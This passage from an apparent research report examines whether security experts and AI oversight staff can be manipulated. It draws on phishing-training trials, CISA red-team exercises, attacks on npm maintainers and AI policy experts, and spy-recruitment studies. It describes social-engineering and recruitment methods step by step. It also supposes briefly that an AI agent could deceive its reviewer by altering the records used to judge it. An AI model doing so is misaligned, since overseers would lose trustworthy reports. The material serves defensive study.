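The control group was small because the company needed most employees to complete their annual training on time. Its click rate has a margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego Health. Employees in the control group had probably also taken security courses in earlier years. The trial is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from one more round of lessons, but weak evidence that training has no effect at all.

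Rozema and Davis also rated each email with the Phish Scale, a method from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for measuring how hard a phishing email is to spot. The rating depends on how many visible clues the email contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work. Click rates rose from 7.0% for easy emails to 8.7% for medium ones and 15.0% for hard ones.

Training may have helped with the hard emails. Its estimated effect on clicks was 9 to 10 percentage points more favourable for hard emails than for easy ones, where trained staff seemed to click more than untrained staff. Rozema and Davis describe the overall interaction between training and difficulty as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

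This pattern needs another test before anyone relies on it, because only about 170 untrained employees received a hard email if the company distributed the emails evenly. But a capable attacker would send hard emails, so training that helped only with those would be more valuable than the average result suggests.

### Whether training fails or is badly delivered

Most earlier studies found that training worked. Ho and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people recognised more phishing emails after lessons, and workplace studies in which click rates fell over time. Tóth and colleagues ran phishing tests with immediate feedback at 20 companies for a year. The success rate of their phishing emails fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

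A falling rate is weak evidence without an untrained group, because the later emails may simply have been easier to spot. At UC San Diego Health, the click rate ranged from under 2% to 31% depending on the email, a much larger difference than the fall that Tóth and colleagues observed. To reduce this problem, they assigned employees to groups at random and accounted for the month in their analysis, but they acknowledge that this did not fully remove it. They also found that during hiring periods, new employees made up less than a tenth of the workforce but caused about a quarter of the failures. Established staff may have done better because of training, or because they were familiar with the company's normal messages.

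Laboratory experiments usually have a proper comparison, but their participants behave differently from busy employees. Volunteers in one study that Ho and colleagues describe spent 15 minutes on training, whereas three quarters of visits to the training pages at UC San Diego Health lasted a minute or less. Supporters of training can fairly reply that when hardly anyone reads the lesson, a trial tests how the lesson was delivered more than what it teaches.

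The design of the lesson may also matter. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, clicking on one test barely affected the chance of clicking on the next when the training page focused on emotions or mental shortcuts and also told people how to report phishing. Pages that marked the clues in the email seemed to make people slightly more likely to click on the next test. Each test used a different email and a different page, so the researchers could not cleanly separate their effects.

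Making people finish the lessons produced no clear improvement at the financial technology company, and the compulsory annual course at UC San Diego Health had no visible benefit either. This suggests that delivery is not the whole problem. Interviews in the 2024 Swiss trial suggest that the lessons did little because the people who fell for phishing already knew the material.

The evidence is therefore strong enough to reject the idea that putting more staff through standard courses will make them safe, but it does not rule out better training. Ho and colleagues note that very different methods, such as individual lessons from a live instructor, might work much better, though they would have to be affordable.

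Technical staff probably have even less to gain from standard lessons. The experts Wash interviewed already knew how to check a link, but they struggled to become suspicious enough to do so. Teaching them about web addresses again does not solve that problem.

### Showing people that they can be fooled

Another approach is to change how vulnerable people believe they are. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues tested this with advertisements in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (2002). In the first of three experiments, they taught participants to resist adverts that relied on a false authority, such as an actor posing as an expert. The participants then found those adverts less persuasive and adverts that used authority legitimately more persuasive, so they had learned to tell the two apart rather than to distrust everything.

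In the second experiment, the effect persisted, extended to new adverts and appeared outside the laboratory. In the third, resistance was greatest when the researchers showed participants that they had been fooled. Sagarin and colleagues concluded that training is likely to work if it makes people see that a message is unfairly manipulative and accept that such messages could fool them.

Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, applied the same approach to false claims that a product is scarce. Sagarin worked on both studies, so the later one is not an independent replication. Judging an advert is also very different from handling email at work, because participants in an advertising experiment are already paying attention to the persuasion.

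The weak results of embedded training suggest that showing people they have been fooled by a simulated phishing email is not enough to teach them that they are vulnerable. In the ETH Zurich trial, many people who remembered the training page said it made them feel protected. Most employees interviewed by Caputo and colleagues also felt safer behind the company's security systems and were more willing to click at work than at home.

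A similar exercise for reviewers of AI agents could show them a misleading request they had approved and explain how it misled them. To test whether this helped, an organisation would need to train some reviewers and not others, then count the bad requests each group caught and the good requests each group wrongly rejected. Wrongful rejections matter because a reviewer who became suspicious of everything would catch more bad requests without getting any better at recognising manipulation.

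## Red-team exercises against technical organisations

In red-team exercises, authorised attackers target working organisations and, like real attackers, follow a failed message with a better one. The training trials did not include these follow-ups. In the published red-team exercises, the attackers usually fooled somebody, and the damage depended mostly on technical barriers and on how the security staff responded.

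### How an exercise differs from an experiment

*Red Team*, part of GitLab's staff handbook, describes how the software company's authorised attackers work. They pick an adversary that might threaten the company, build tools like the adversary's and attack in secret. Some attacks have no set end date and can last for months. If employees ask whether something suspicious is a test, the red team will not answer, because it wants them to treat everything suspicious as a possible real attack.

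A red team changes its approach until something works and usually has no comparison group, whereas an experimenter gives the same message to different groups and compares them. A red team's success at a software company therefore doesn't show whether it would have got into a law firm more easily.

Exercises also have rules that criminals ignore. An older version of GitLab's *Red Team Rules of Engagement* put an employee's laptop off limits unless the employee had agreed to take part. The exercises below relied on deception, so they do not show how staff would respond to a bribe or a threat.

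### GitLab's test of its own staff

In 2020 GitLab's red team emailed 50 employees a fake offer of a laptop upgrade. SiliconANGLE's *GitLab runs phishing test against employees* (2020) reported that 17 of the 50 (34%) clicked the link and 10 (20%) went on to enter login details on a fake page. Only six (12%) reported the email to the security team.

Hoxhunt's *Why 20% of GitLab's Employees Failed the Phishing Test* describes the 50 employees as a random sample. If so, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 21% to 49% for clicking, 10% to 34% for entering login details and 5% to 24% for reporting. The sample is large enough to show that GitLab's staff were not almost immune to phishing, but too small to show whether they did better or worse than people elsewhere. The published figures also don't separate engineers from other employees.

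GitLab's head of security, Johnathan Hunt, had expected more people to fall for the phishing email. ITPro's *GitLab phished its employees and 20% handed over credentials* quotes him as saying that some vendors put the average success rate at 30% to 40%. GitLab's click rate was within that range and its login rate was below it, so whether GitLab did better than average depends on what the vendors were counting.

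htxt.co.za's *GitLab ran a phishing test on 50 employees and 34 percent failed* (2020) lists signs that the red team said employees could have noticed. One was technical, since the sender's address used a domain similar to GitLab's real one. Two others took no technical expertise to notice. The email mentioned an older laptop model than most staff already had, and nobody had announced an upgrade in the company's chat system or on a call.

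The test left out multi-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The red team also chose to record only login names or email addresses, although a real attacker could have captured passwords too. The 20% is therefore the share of people who were fooled, and an attacker might have got into a smaller share of accounts.

### Government tests of trained defenders

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs longer exercises, in which its team breaks into a network and tries to reach the most sensitive systems. Four reports since 2023 cover five organisations, all with professional security staff. CISA (2023) described a test of a large critical infrastructure organisation. In July 2024, CISA published the results of an unannounced test of a federal agency, and in November 2024 its *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* covered a second infrastructure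 organisation. *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* (Starks, 2026) reported on the newest tests, of a government organisation and a water utility.

| Organisation and date of report | Result of phishing | Response of the security staff |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure organisation, February 2023 | Two of seven targets gave access, and one more person did in a second round | Did not detect the team during the covert phase |
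| Federal agency, July 2024 | One person gave access | Did not detect the team until it identified itself after five months |
| Infrastructure organisation, November 2024 | One of 13 targets ran the team's files, but security software blocked them | Found much of the team's activity after CISA warned them of a weakness |
| Government organisation, August 2026 | The team got into several computers | Received alerts but did not act on them |
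| Water utility, August 2026 | Three people clicked | Isolated the three computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes |

Good technical security can push an attacker towards people. At the infrastructure organisation in the 2023 report, the team found no easy way in through any of more than three million internet addresses, so it turned to phishing. But an attacker may not need to fool anyone. When phishing failed in the exercise reported in November 2024, the team got in through a program that gave remote control of a web server, probably left there by someone taking part in an earlier security test. The organisation's security staff had warned managers about the vulnerable software, and the managers had accepted the risk.

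The phishing results are weak evidence about technical experts because, at the federal agency and the second infrastructure organisation, the team targeted people who dealt with the public or other outsiders. However, an attacker who wants an expert's access can start with someone easier to reach. In the exercise reported in 2023, the team used its first victims' access to find out which employees had administrator rights on an important server, then sent phishing emails to those employees and fooled one. At an AI company, an attacker might first fool a recruiter, use the recruiter's access to learn who can approve what, and only then contact an evaluator.

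The exercises tested the security staff more directly, since they were working in their own field, and they still missed most of what the red team did. In the 2023 report, CISA followed the covert phase with 13 actions meant to provoke a response, and ten got none. Antivirus software removed one malicious file automatically, four employees reported a simulated ransomware attack, and defenders isolated one computer that was collecting information about the network.

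The red team often left signs, but they did not reach anyone who would act on them. At the federal agency, security software had caught several of the team's tools, but defenders did not always check its alerts as part of their daily work. System administrators spent weeks investigating strange network behaviour without the security operations centre knowing. The red team watched them and set up its access again elsewhere. At the government organisation in the 2026 report, thousands of false alarms hid the real ones.

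The red team deceived the federal agency's forensic analysts by altering the dates on files, which counts as manipulation, unlike simply going undetected. The analysts trusted those dates and misjudged when the breach had happened, although other timestamps on the same files would have exposed the change. A reviewer who judges an AI agent by records that the agent can edit can be deceived in the same way, however well the reviewer understands the records.

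The two exercises in the 2026 report come closest to a controlled comparison. CISA ran them at the same time, using nearly identical methods, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). People at both organisations fell for phishing, and the main difference was what the security staff did next. Two organisations are too few to establish why they acted differently. The phishing emails at the government organisation also came from an internal address, which may have made them more convincing.

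The water utility also succeeded only partly. After its defenders shut the team out, colleagues who knew about the exercise gave the team equivalent access so the test could continue. The team then moved through business and cloud systems until defenders caught it again near the industrial control network. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA as saying that it gained full control of the domain (the system that manages accounts and computers) at both organisations.

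Several of the barriers that worked would have done so even if the employee suspected nothing. In the 2023 report, a multi-factor prompt kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team also failed to crack the password of any of the 610 service accounts it tried there, or of the 115 it tried at the second infrastructure organisation. At that second organisation, the team's files were blocked by a security product that the team did not know about and had not tested them against. The organisation's defenders later reduced the team's access to four computers, then agreed to stand down so that the exercise could continue.

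CISA notes that its team ran out of time before it could try ways around the multi-factor prompt, so a barrier that held for three months might not hold for a year. These five cases also don't show how often attackers succeed in general, because most of the organisations asked for the test and CISA seldom publishes its results.

### Robin Sage and professional trust

Manipulation can also begin with a professional relationship rather than a malicious link. Between December 2009 and January 2010, security specialist Thomas Ryan ran social media profiles for "Robin Sage", an invented security analyst. He wanted to see how gender, occupation, credentials and shared contacts affected people's willingness to trust a stranger, according to InfoconDB's *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (2010), a summary of his talk at the Black Hat security conference.

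The profile attracted contacts from the US military, government and companies. Wikipedia's *Robin Sage* reports that some of them sent Sage private documents to review and invited her to speak at conferences. Ryan also gained access to email addresses and bank accounts, and worked out the locations of secret military units from soldiers' photographs. The CIA and the FBI were among the few organisations where nobody befriended her.

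Some people realised the profile was fake and warned others, but no central warning went out, and people kept connecting with her. As at the federal agency, the suspicions of a few people did little to protect everyone else.

Ryan's method was weak. He did not vary the profile between targets, so the effect of Sage's gender cannot be separated from the effects of her claimed job and her growing list of contacts. A second profile with a man's name and the same credentials would have helped isolate the effect of gender. Accepting a contact request is also a poor measure of being manipulated, because it takes little effort and some people accept almost everyone. Others may have accepted out of curiosity about a profile they already doubted.

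Sending private documents to a stranger is a more serious failure, but a count of contacts does not measure how many people did that. AI researchers often review each other's drafts and invite each other to speak, so they would not find such a request strange.

### Spear phishing written by AI

Language models can now do much of the work of spear phishing, phishing tailored to a particular person or small group. Heiding and colleagues ran an early test of AI-written messages in 2024, but models have improved a great deal since.

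*Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) summarises the largest comparison, which involved 9,000 people at a university. Phishing emails written by a language model were as effective as those written by communications professionals. Both kinds of email came from within the university. Because of the study's size, this is the best available evidence that AI-written phishing can match skilled human writing. But communications professionals do not normally deceive people as part of their job, and an experienced attacker might have done better than both.

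*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested emails that a model had tailored using people's public social media posts. One group of participants rated the realism of these emails, and another rated phishing examples from APWG, an industry group that collects reports of real attacks. The AI-written emails averaged 4.17, and the APWG examples averaged 3.77. Both groups had moderate knowledge of phishing.

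Factors other than AI may have contributed to the gap. Real phishing emails are often sent in bulk, so the study may partly have compared tailored messages with untailored ones. The group that judged the AI-written emails also scored slightly lower on phishing knowledge (0.51 compared with 0.58). Participants rated the emails as examples, so the study did not measure how many would have clicked on them at work.

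Among the 35 AI-written emails, those that seemed more personal tended to seem less suspicious (a correlation of −0.49), as did those with a more believable sender (−0.44). The same people gave all these ratings, so a general feeling that an email was genuine could have influenced every score. Still, the pattern fits Wash's account, in which small discrepancies first make experts uneasy.

Neither study gives separate results for technical experts, so it is unclear whether they keep the advantage that technical students had over other students against cruder messages. The fall in cost may matter more to an oversight team than better writing. An attacker who once had time to research one evaluator could now send a different message to each of 30, and a warning about one message would not help the others recognise theirs. Email filters may not make up for this. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website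 Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* cites research in which existing filters and detectors based on language models gave insufficient protection against attacks reworded by AI agents.

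## Reported attacks on security specialists, developers and AI experts

Attackers have fooled people who know a lot about computer security, sometimes with a single email and sometimes after weeks of friendly contact. In 2025 and 2026, they deceived a well-known security writer and two developers whose code runs inside a vast number of other programs. Suspected Chinese hackers also approached AI policy specialists, although no successful theft from them is publicly known. The victims' accounts are especially useful because they describe what each person noticed and why they carried on anyway.

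### A security writer's newsletter

Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people when their data has leaked, and he often discusses scams on the radio. In March 2025, while badly jet-lagged in London, he typed the password for his newsletter's Mailchimp account into a fake login page. The day before, he had spent a couple of hours with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre discussing how to promote passkeys, a login method that will not work on a fake site.

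The attackers' email made Hunt believe he would be unable to send his newsletter. In *A Sneaky Phish Just Grabbed my Mailchimp Mailing List*, he wrote that it created the right amount of urgency. He had spotted a great many similar messages before and thought tiredness was a major reason he missed this one.

Two warning signs did not stop Hunt. His password manager, which fills in a saved password only at the web address where he registered, left the box empty. He knew that genuine companies often register customers at one address and log them in at another, so he had an innocent explanation ready, as did the university employee Alice in Nthala and Wash's experiment. The sender's address was also plainly wrong, but the email program on his phone did not show it, and by the time he could see it on his computer, he had already decided to log in. The login page did not seem odd either, because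 Mailchimp made him log in again on every visit.

He then entered a one-time code, and the page froze. Within moments he realised what had happened and changed his password on the real site, but the attackers' software had already exported about 16,000 subscriber records. The one-time code had not protected him because the software could pass it straight to Mailchimp, which offered no phishing-resistant alternative.

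Hunt's expertise helped him more after the attack than during it. He published a warning about half an hour later, notified his subscribers, and deleted an access key that could have let the attackers back in. A less experienced victim might have taken days to notice the attack.

Hunt doubted that the attackers had singled him out, and someone who runs another well-known website told him they had received the same email. If he is right, the attackers did not need to know he was jet-lagged, because anyone who emails enough experts will reach some of them when they are tired or distracted.

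### A false security notice

Josh Junon helps maintain some of the most widely used packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The Stack reported that software he maintained was downloaded 2.6 billion times a week. He had also made more than 1,800 contributions on the code-sharing site GitHub in the previous year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Open Source Community Thwarts Massive npm Supply Chain Attack*.

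On 8 September 2025, Junon received an email, supposedly from npm, about resetting his two-factor authentication. He logged in to a fake npm site and entered a one-time code. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the attackers used his account to add malicious code to at least 18 packages. The sender's address ended in ".help" instead of npm's usual ".com", a difference a developer can recognise at a glance if something makes them look. Junon thought the message looked very legitimate. In a post reproduced in fasterthanli.me's *color npm package compromised*, he apologised for not paying more attention and added, "Not like me; have had a stressful week."

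Junon learned of the attack when Charlie Eriksen wrote to him on the social network Bluesky, about an hour after the malicious versions began to appear. Aikido, a security company that scans new versions of popular packages, had detected the added code. Junon told Aikido in an interview that npm's password reset had not worked and that his only recourse had been a public help form.

Outsiders caught the attack within two hours, and the thieves got less than $1,000 in cryptocurrency. The damage was limited partly because of this outside monitoring and partly because the attackers wanted only cryptocurrency. Experts told Krebs on Security that slightly different code could have caused a far more disruptive outbreak, so the small loss does not mean that the defences were good.

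### Two weeks of preparation

A slower attack in March 2026 reached Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a package that programs use to exchange data over the internet. (It is unrelated to the news site Axios.) Phoenix Security's *axios Backdoored on npm* (2026) puts its downloads at more than 40 million a week. The Hacker News (2026) identified the attackers as UNC1069, a group that security researchers link to North Korea.

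Saayman published his own account, which Solar Designer (2026) copied to a security mailing list. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company contacted him. The attackers invited him to a workspace with the company's branding on Slack, a chat service. It had channels where people shared LinkedIn posts. It also had profiles of the company's team and of other open-source maintainers, which he later presumed were fake. The attackers then arranged a video meeting on Microsoft Teams, where several people seemed to be present.

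During the meeting, Saayman saw a notice that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the missing item because he presumed it had to do with Teams, but the program gave the attackers control of his computer. He missed the warning sign of being asked to install software during a call. Nobody had asked him for anything dangerous in the previous fortnight. He described the whole approach as extremely well coordinated and professional.

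The attackers published two malicious versions of axios on 31 March, and outsiders detected them within about 40 minutes of the first release. Users posted warnings on the project's page, but the attackers used Saayman's account to delete them. Another maintainer, known as DigitalBrainJS, drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which removed both versions about three hours after the first appeared. According to Datadog Security Labs, DigitalBrainJS could not shut out the hijacked account because that account had higher permissions.

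Phoenix Security found that the malicious versions had bypassed the project's usual signed release process, a warning sign that outsiders could check without judging anyone's sincerity. The sign appeared too late to keep Saayman from being fooled, but software that refused any release without the usual signature would have rejected both versions.

#### How the deception reached OpenAI

A computer that OpenAI used to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of Axios. It had access to a certificate that proves to customers that an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made their own software look like OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attackers probably did not get the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps in the signing process ran. The company replaced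 the certificate anyway and found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

OpenAI traced its exposure to a configuration mistake. The signing process accepted whatever code currently carried a given label instead of one fixed version, and it had no minimum age for new packages. The malicious versions were available for only about three hours, so a one-day waiting period would have kept them out.

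The attackers deceived an outside volunteer whom OpenAI had not hired or trained. Even if an AI company made all its oversight staff immune to manipulation, it would still depend on the judgement of many outsiders like this volunteer.

#### Those who got away

The same attackers approached many other maintainers, often posing as company owners, recruiters or podcast hosts, according to Help Net Security's *Social engineering attacks on open source developers are escalating*. Their targets included the chief executive and several engineers of Socket, which specialises in open-source security. SecurityWeek also names a contributor to the security working group of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript.

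Matteo Collina, another Node.js maintainer, received a Slack message on 2 April, two days after the malicious versions of axios appeared. He wrote in his newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, that he was wary because he did not know the sender or the domain the invitation came from, they kept pressing him to act, and the "review software" they wanted him to install was a direct download instead of an app store install. He found the conversation "a little too professional and urgent".

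Yet a security researcher at Socket, quoted in Hackread's *UNC1069 Targets Node.js Maintainers via Fake LinkedIn, Slack Profiles*, described the approach as "not urgent, pressing, or suspicious at all". The attackers would book a call for the following week, then postpone it by another week. The attackers may have treated people differently, or Collina may have noticed the urgency only in hindsight. Staff who had learned to treat urgency as the main sign of manipulation would have missed the slower approach.

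Collina also admitted that he might have clicked if he had had more time that day. Being busy may have protected him, because the attackers needed him to set aside his work and take part in what they proposed, though it is usually a reason people miss warning signs.

### Invitations to AI policy experts

The case closest to AI oversight involved people who study how governments should regulate AI. In *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), the security company Proofpoint described several attempts in July 2026 to steal the logins of American AI policy experts. It attributed them to a group it calls TA419, which it considers aligned with China. AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026) explains that Proofpoint based this assessment on the group's malicious software, internet infrastructure and choice of targets. The report does not directly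 link the group to the Chinese government, and China denies conducting cyber espionage.

The attackers posed as Lynne Parker, a former deputy director of the White House science and technology office, and later as the economist Heidi Crebo-Rediker. They invited experts to join a nonexistent "AI Policy Advisory Committee" or to contribute to a Senate committee's report on export controls. In February they had emailed a think tank analyst, posing as a senior Anthropic employee. The subject line was "Request for Feedback on Military Integration of Claude", a topic of public controversy at the time (Markovic, 2026, *Chinese spies impersonate White House, Anthropic figures to phish AI policy experts*).

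In the July campaigns, the attackers sent a malicious link only after the expert had replied to a first email. The link led to a fake login page for Microsoft's file-sharing service. By then the expert was expecting a document from someone they had agreed to talk to. As with Hunt and Junon, a one-time code would not have protected anyone who logged in there.

Alex Engler, a former White House official who heads a centre on technology and democracy at the University of Pennsylvania, was one of the targets. He told Reuters that the invitation from "Parker" had felt "slightly, nebulously off". He asked others in the field about it, which required no technical skill, and realised that the sender was an impostor. The IT experts Wash interviewed also described starting with a vague discomfort.

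No attempt in these campaigns is publicly known to have succeeded. *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation* (Otto, 2026) points out that Proofpoint's report names no victims and does not state whether the attackers got into any account. It is therefore unclear whether every target resisted. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets at a handful of organisations, so even one success would have meant a success rate above 10%.

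The targets were policy experts, and Proofpoint thought the attackers wanted to learn about American policymaking as well as technology. But these experts also talk to evaluators and safety researchers, and an attacker who stole one of their accounts could write to others under a real person's name. Attackers have also tried to reach AI companies more directly. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) described an earlier Proofpoint report that a Chinese-speaking group had sent an AI-themed email, designed to install malicious software, to fewer than ten people connected with one leading American AI organisation.

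Proofpoint advises likely targets to treat unexpected contact about their field as a possible pretext and to verify it through another channel (Mascellino, 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy*). The company sells email security, so it benefits from concern about such attacks, but the advice takes almost no effort to follow.

### Why the requests seemed normal

In the slower attacks, the attackers used the target's professional interests to start a conversation. A stranger has little reason to ask an accountant for comments on the military use of Claude, but an AI policy analyst might be flattered by the request. GitHub's *Security alert* (2023) warned of a similar approach, in which attackers invited employees of technology firms, a few of them connected with cybersecurity, to work on shared code that depended on malicious packages.

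These approaches were harder to resist because the attackers made contact before sending a link or download. Saayman and the policy experts first had to decide whether to talk to someone, which carries little risk and is often part of the job. Advice about checking links didn't help at that stage because there was no link yet. Once the link or download arrived, refusing it meant treating a new acquaintance as a criminal. Some people who recruit employees as spies also begin with professional contact and small requests.

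The two single-email attacks relied on the trust Hunt and Junon already had in the companies named on the emails, rather than on trust built up in the sender as a person. Each man thought he was looking after an account he needed for his work.

Hunt blamed tiredness, and Junon mentioned a stressful week. OpenSourceMalware's *The Social Engineering Playbook Attackers Use to Target OSS Maintainers* also describes maintainers as overworked, and it lists the compression tool XZ Utils among the projects that attackers reached through social engineering. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but these accounts cannot establish it. People look for an explanation after a mistake, and nobody recorded how often Hunt or Junon had deleted phishing emails when they were just as tired. A fair test would compare the same people's decisions when rested and when tired.

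In each successful attack, the dangerous step took seconds and looked like routine maintenance. Hunt logged in, Junon dealt with a security setting and Saayman installed what appeared to be an update. If an organisation asked its staff to be suspicious of every such step, they would have to stop work many times a day. A more realistic approach is to identify the few steps that could do serious damage, such as publishing software or changing who has access, and protect those even when the person taking them suspects nothing.

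### Why these cases cannot give a rate

These cases prove that experts can be fooled, but they don't show how often, because the public hears about an attack mainly when it caused visible damage or when someone noticed it and chose to speak. Experts rarely write about the phishing emails they delete and cannot report deceptions they never discover.

Published stories reveal little about how often experts are fooled. Suppose attackers approach 1,000 experts and the public later hears 20 stories, half of them from people who were fooled. The share of all 1,000 who were fooled could still be low or high.

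| | If experts are rarely fooled | If experts are often fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Experts approached | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fooled | 10 (1%) | 200 (20%) |
| Fooled, and the story becomes public | 10 | 10 |
| Not fooled, and the story becomes public | 10 | 10 |

A reader who took the stories as a fair sample would estimate the rate at 50%, which is wrong in both cases. Calculating the true rate requires knowing what share of successful attacks and what share of failed attacks become public, and nobody knows either figure.

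Security companies often face the same problem. The head of Dream Security, an Israeli firm, told the news site Axios that a campaign aimed at diplomats had infected "a lot of people", but that the firm did not know who or how many (*Chinese phishers impersonate U.S. policy briefings*, 2026). A company like this may see the attackers' tools but not how recipients decided to respond.

The axios attack comes closest to providing a count, because other targets came forward afterwards. Published accounts name at least nine maintainers, including Saayman, the only one known to have lost control of a package. One in nine is not a reliable estimate of how often the attackers fool experts. The nine are prominent people who were willing to talk, several Socket engineers were also targets, and anyone who installed the malicious software without noticing would not be listed among those who escaped.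 Some of the others may also have escaped because news of the axios attack put them on guard.

A single failure can also mislead by making an expert seem easier to deceive than he is. Hunt had recognised so many phishing emails that his failure rate per message must have been very low, perhaps far lower than an ordinary user's. One mistake still gave the attacker his whole mailing list. An employer could learn more by recording every suspicious approach that staff report, including the ones they refused, although the record would still omit any deception that nobody recognised.

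## Espionage cases and how insiders are recruited

Some people who spied for foreign governments were intelligence professionals who knew how spies are recruited. Others were scientists, engineers or cyber defence specialists. Their cases show that people who understand recruitment methods can still have motives to spy, but not whether experts are easier or harder to recruit than other people, because nobody counts the experts who refuse. More than half of the spies in the main American study volunteered, and the ability to resist recruiters does little to stop people who approach a foreign government themselves.

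### Recruitment step by step

The attackers who fooled Jason Saayman spent about two weeks on him, but someone recruiting a spy may spend years. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013) describes the six steps CIA case officers follow to find and manage spies. The last column of the table suggests what an AI evaluator might notice if a foreign intelligence service used the same method.

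| Step | What the case officer does | What an AI evaluator might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Identifies people who could supply the information | Nothing, or a chat at a conference |
| Assessing | Checks their access, motives and vulnerabilities | Friendly questions about work, money or frustrations |
| Developing | Builds a relationship and tries out small requests | A favour, or a paid opinion paper |
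| Asking | Proposes secret cooperation | A request that is plainly forbidden |
| Handling | Trains the person, sets tasks and collects the results | Regular requests and advice about secrecy |
| Handing over or ending | Introduces another officer or stops contact | A new contact, or silence |

An honest professional acquaintance could do everything the evaluator sees in the first three steps. By the time the forbidden request comes, the evaluator may like the person making it and owe them a favour.

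*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes one recruiter who began recruiting a man who had no current access to secrets. The recruiter, a Louisiana businessman named Tai Shen Kuo, supplied information to a contact who worked for the Chinese government. In the late 1990s he met James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer who was trying to start a consultancy. Kuo suggested that Fondren write opinion papers for a friend in Hong Kong, supposedly an academic, at $800 to $1,500 each. The consultancy never had another client. In 2001 Fondren returned to government work and regained a top-secret clearance. He kept writing the papers, and some contained classified information.

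Kuo used a different story with Gregg Bergersen, a weapons analyst at the Pentagon. He said the information was going to Taiwan, suggested he might make Bergersen a partner in a defence consultancy, and paid for gambling trips to Las Vegas. Bergersen believed the story about Taiwan, but he knew the risk. A hidden camera recorded him telling Kuo that he would go to jail if anyone found out he had shared a classified report. Both men pleaded guilty. Even if Bergersen had seen through the lie about Taiwan, the money and the possible partnership would still have tempted him.

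### Why people agree

Intelligence officers traditionally attribute spying to four motives: money, ideology, compromise and ego. Compromise means blackmail or another form of coercion, and ego includes resentment at being passed over. Burkett considers this list superficial. He argues that it encourages case officers to look for weaknesses and ways to control people, and that it does not explain why someone keeps spying for decades or gives away far more than they intended.

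He prefers six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who also worked on the advertising experiments by Sagarin and colleagues:

- **Reciprocation:** people feel obliged to return a favour.
- **Authority:** they tend to comply with someone who seems to have power or superior knowledge.
- **Scarcity:** an opportunity seems more valuable when it may soon disappear.
- **Commitment and consistency:** people try to act in line with what they have already said or done.
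- **Liking:** they agree more readily with someone they like, especially someone similar to themselves.
- **Social proof:** they look to other people's behaviour to decide what is correct.

Commitment is especially relevant to people who handle confidential work. In Burkett's example, the first request is for an internal telephone directory, which is not public but seems harmless. Someone who has handed it over can tell themselves that they already share information for a good purpose, which makes the next request easier to accept. At an AI company, the equivalent might be the date of the next round of safety tests.

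Burkett applies these ideas to Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who sold secrets to the CIA in the 1950s to support a wife and a mistress. Popov needed the money, but his case officer also strongly reminded him of his older brother, helped him appear competent at work, and reinforced his belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants. Popov's own work in intelligence did not protect him from the appeal of the relationship.

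The evidence for Burkett's account is weaker than he suggests. Cialdini's principles rest on experiments, but the ones Burkett describes concern ordinary requests. In one anecdote, a boy scout offers Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and then a one-dollar chocolate bar, and Cialdini buys two bars despite not liking chocolate. Researchers can't ethically test whether the same techniques would lead people to commit treason. Burkett instead reinterprets famous cases in hindsight, and the six principles are so broad that they could fit almost any friendship.

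The two accounts are compatible because debt or anger may make someone willing to consider spying, while favours, flattery and small commitments may determine how far they go. An engineer's technical knowledge does not clear their debts or give them an obvious reason to refuse a friend's help.

### A study of 209 Americans

Herbig, who worked for the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, studied 209 Americans who began espionage or related offences between 1947 and 2015. The Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a US defence research body that has collected such cases for decades, published her report. Most of the information came from public sources such as press reports and books. The people studied include some who were convicted of espionage, some who accepted lesser charges, and some who defected or died before trial. The related offences include leaks to the press,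 breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets.

The table shows how they started and what their main motive was, grouped by when the espionage began.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 | 209 |
| Volunteered | 34 | 47 | 39 | 120 |
| Recruited | 33 | 27 | 27 | 87 |
| Main motive: money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 102 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 52 |
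| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 | 27 |
| A wish to please or help someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 19 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

Volunteers made up 58% of the 207 people whose route into spying is known. A foreign intelligence service recruited 57 of the other 87, and friends or relatives recruited the remaining 30. Staff who watch only for suspicious foreigners could therefore miss an approach from a friend or relative.

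Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all of which began before 1980. This fits Burkett's account of CIA training, which discourages blackmail because it produces resentful agents who do as little as possible.

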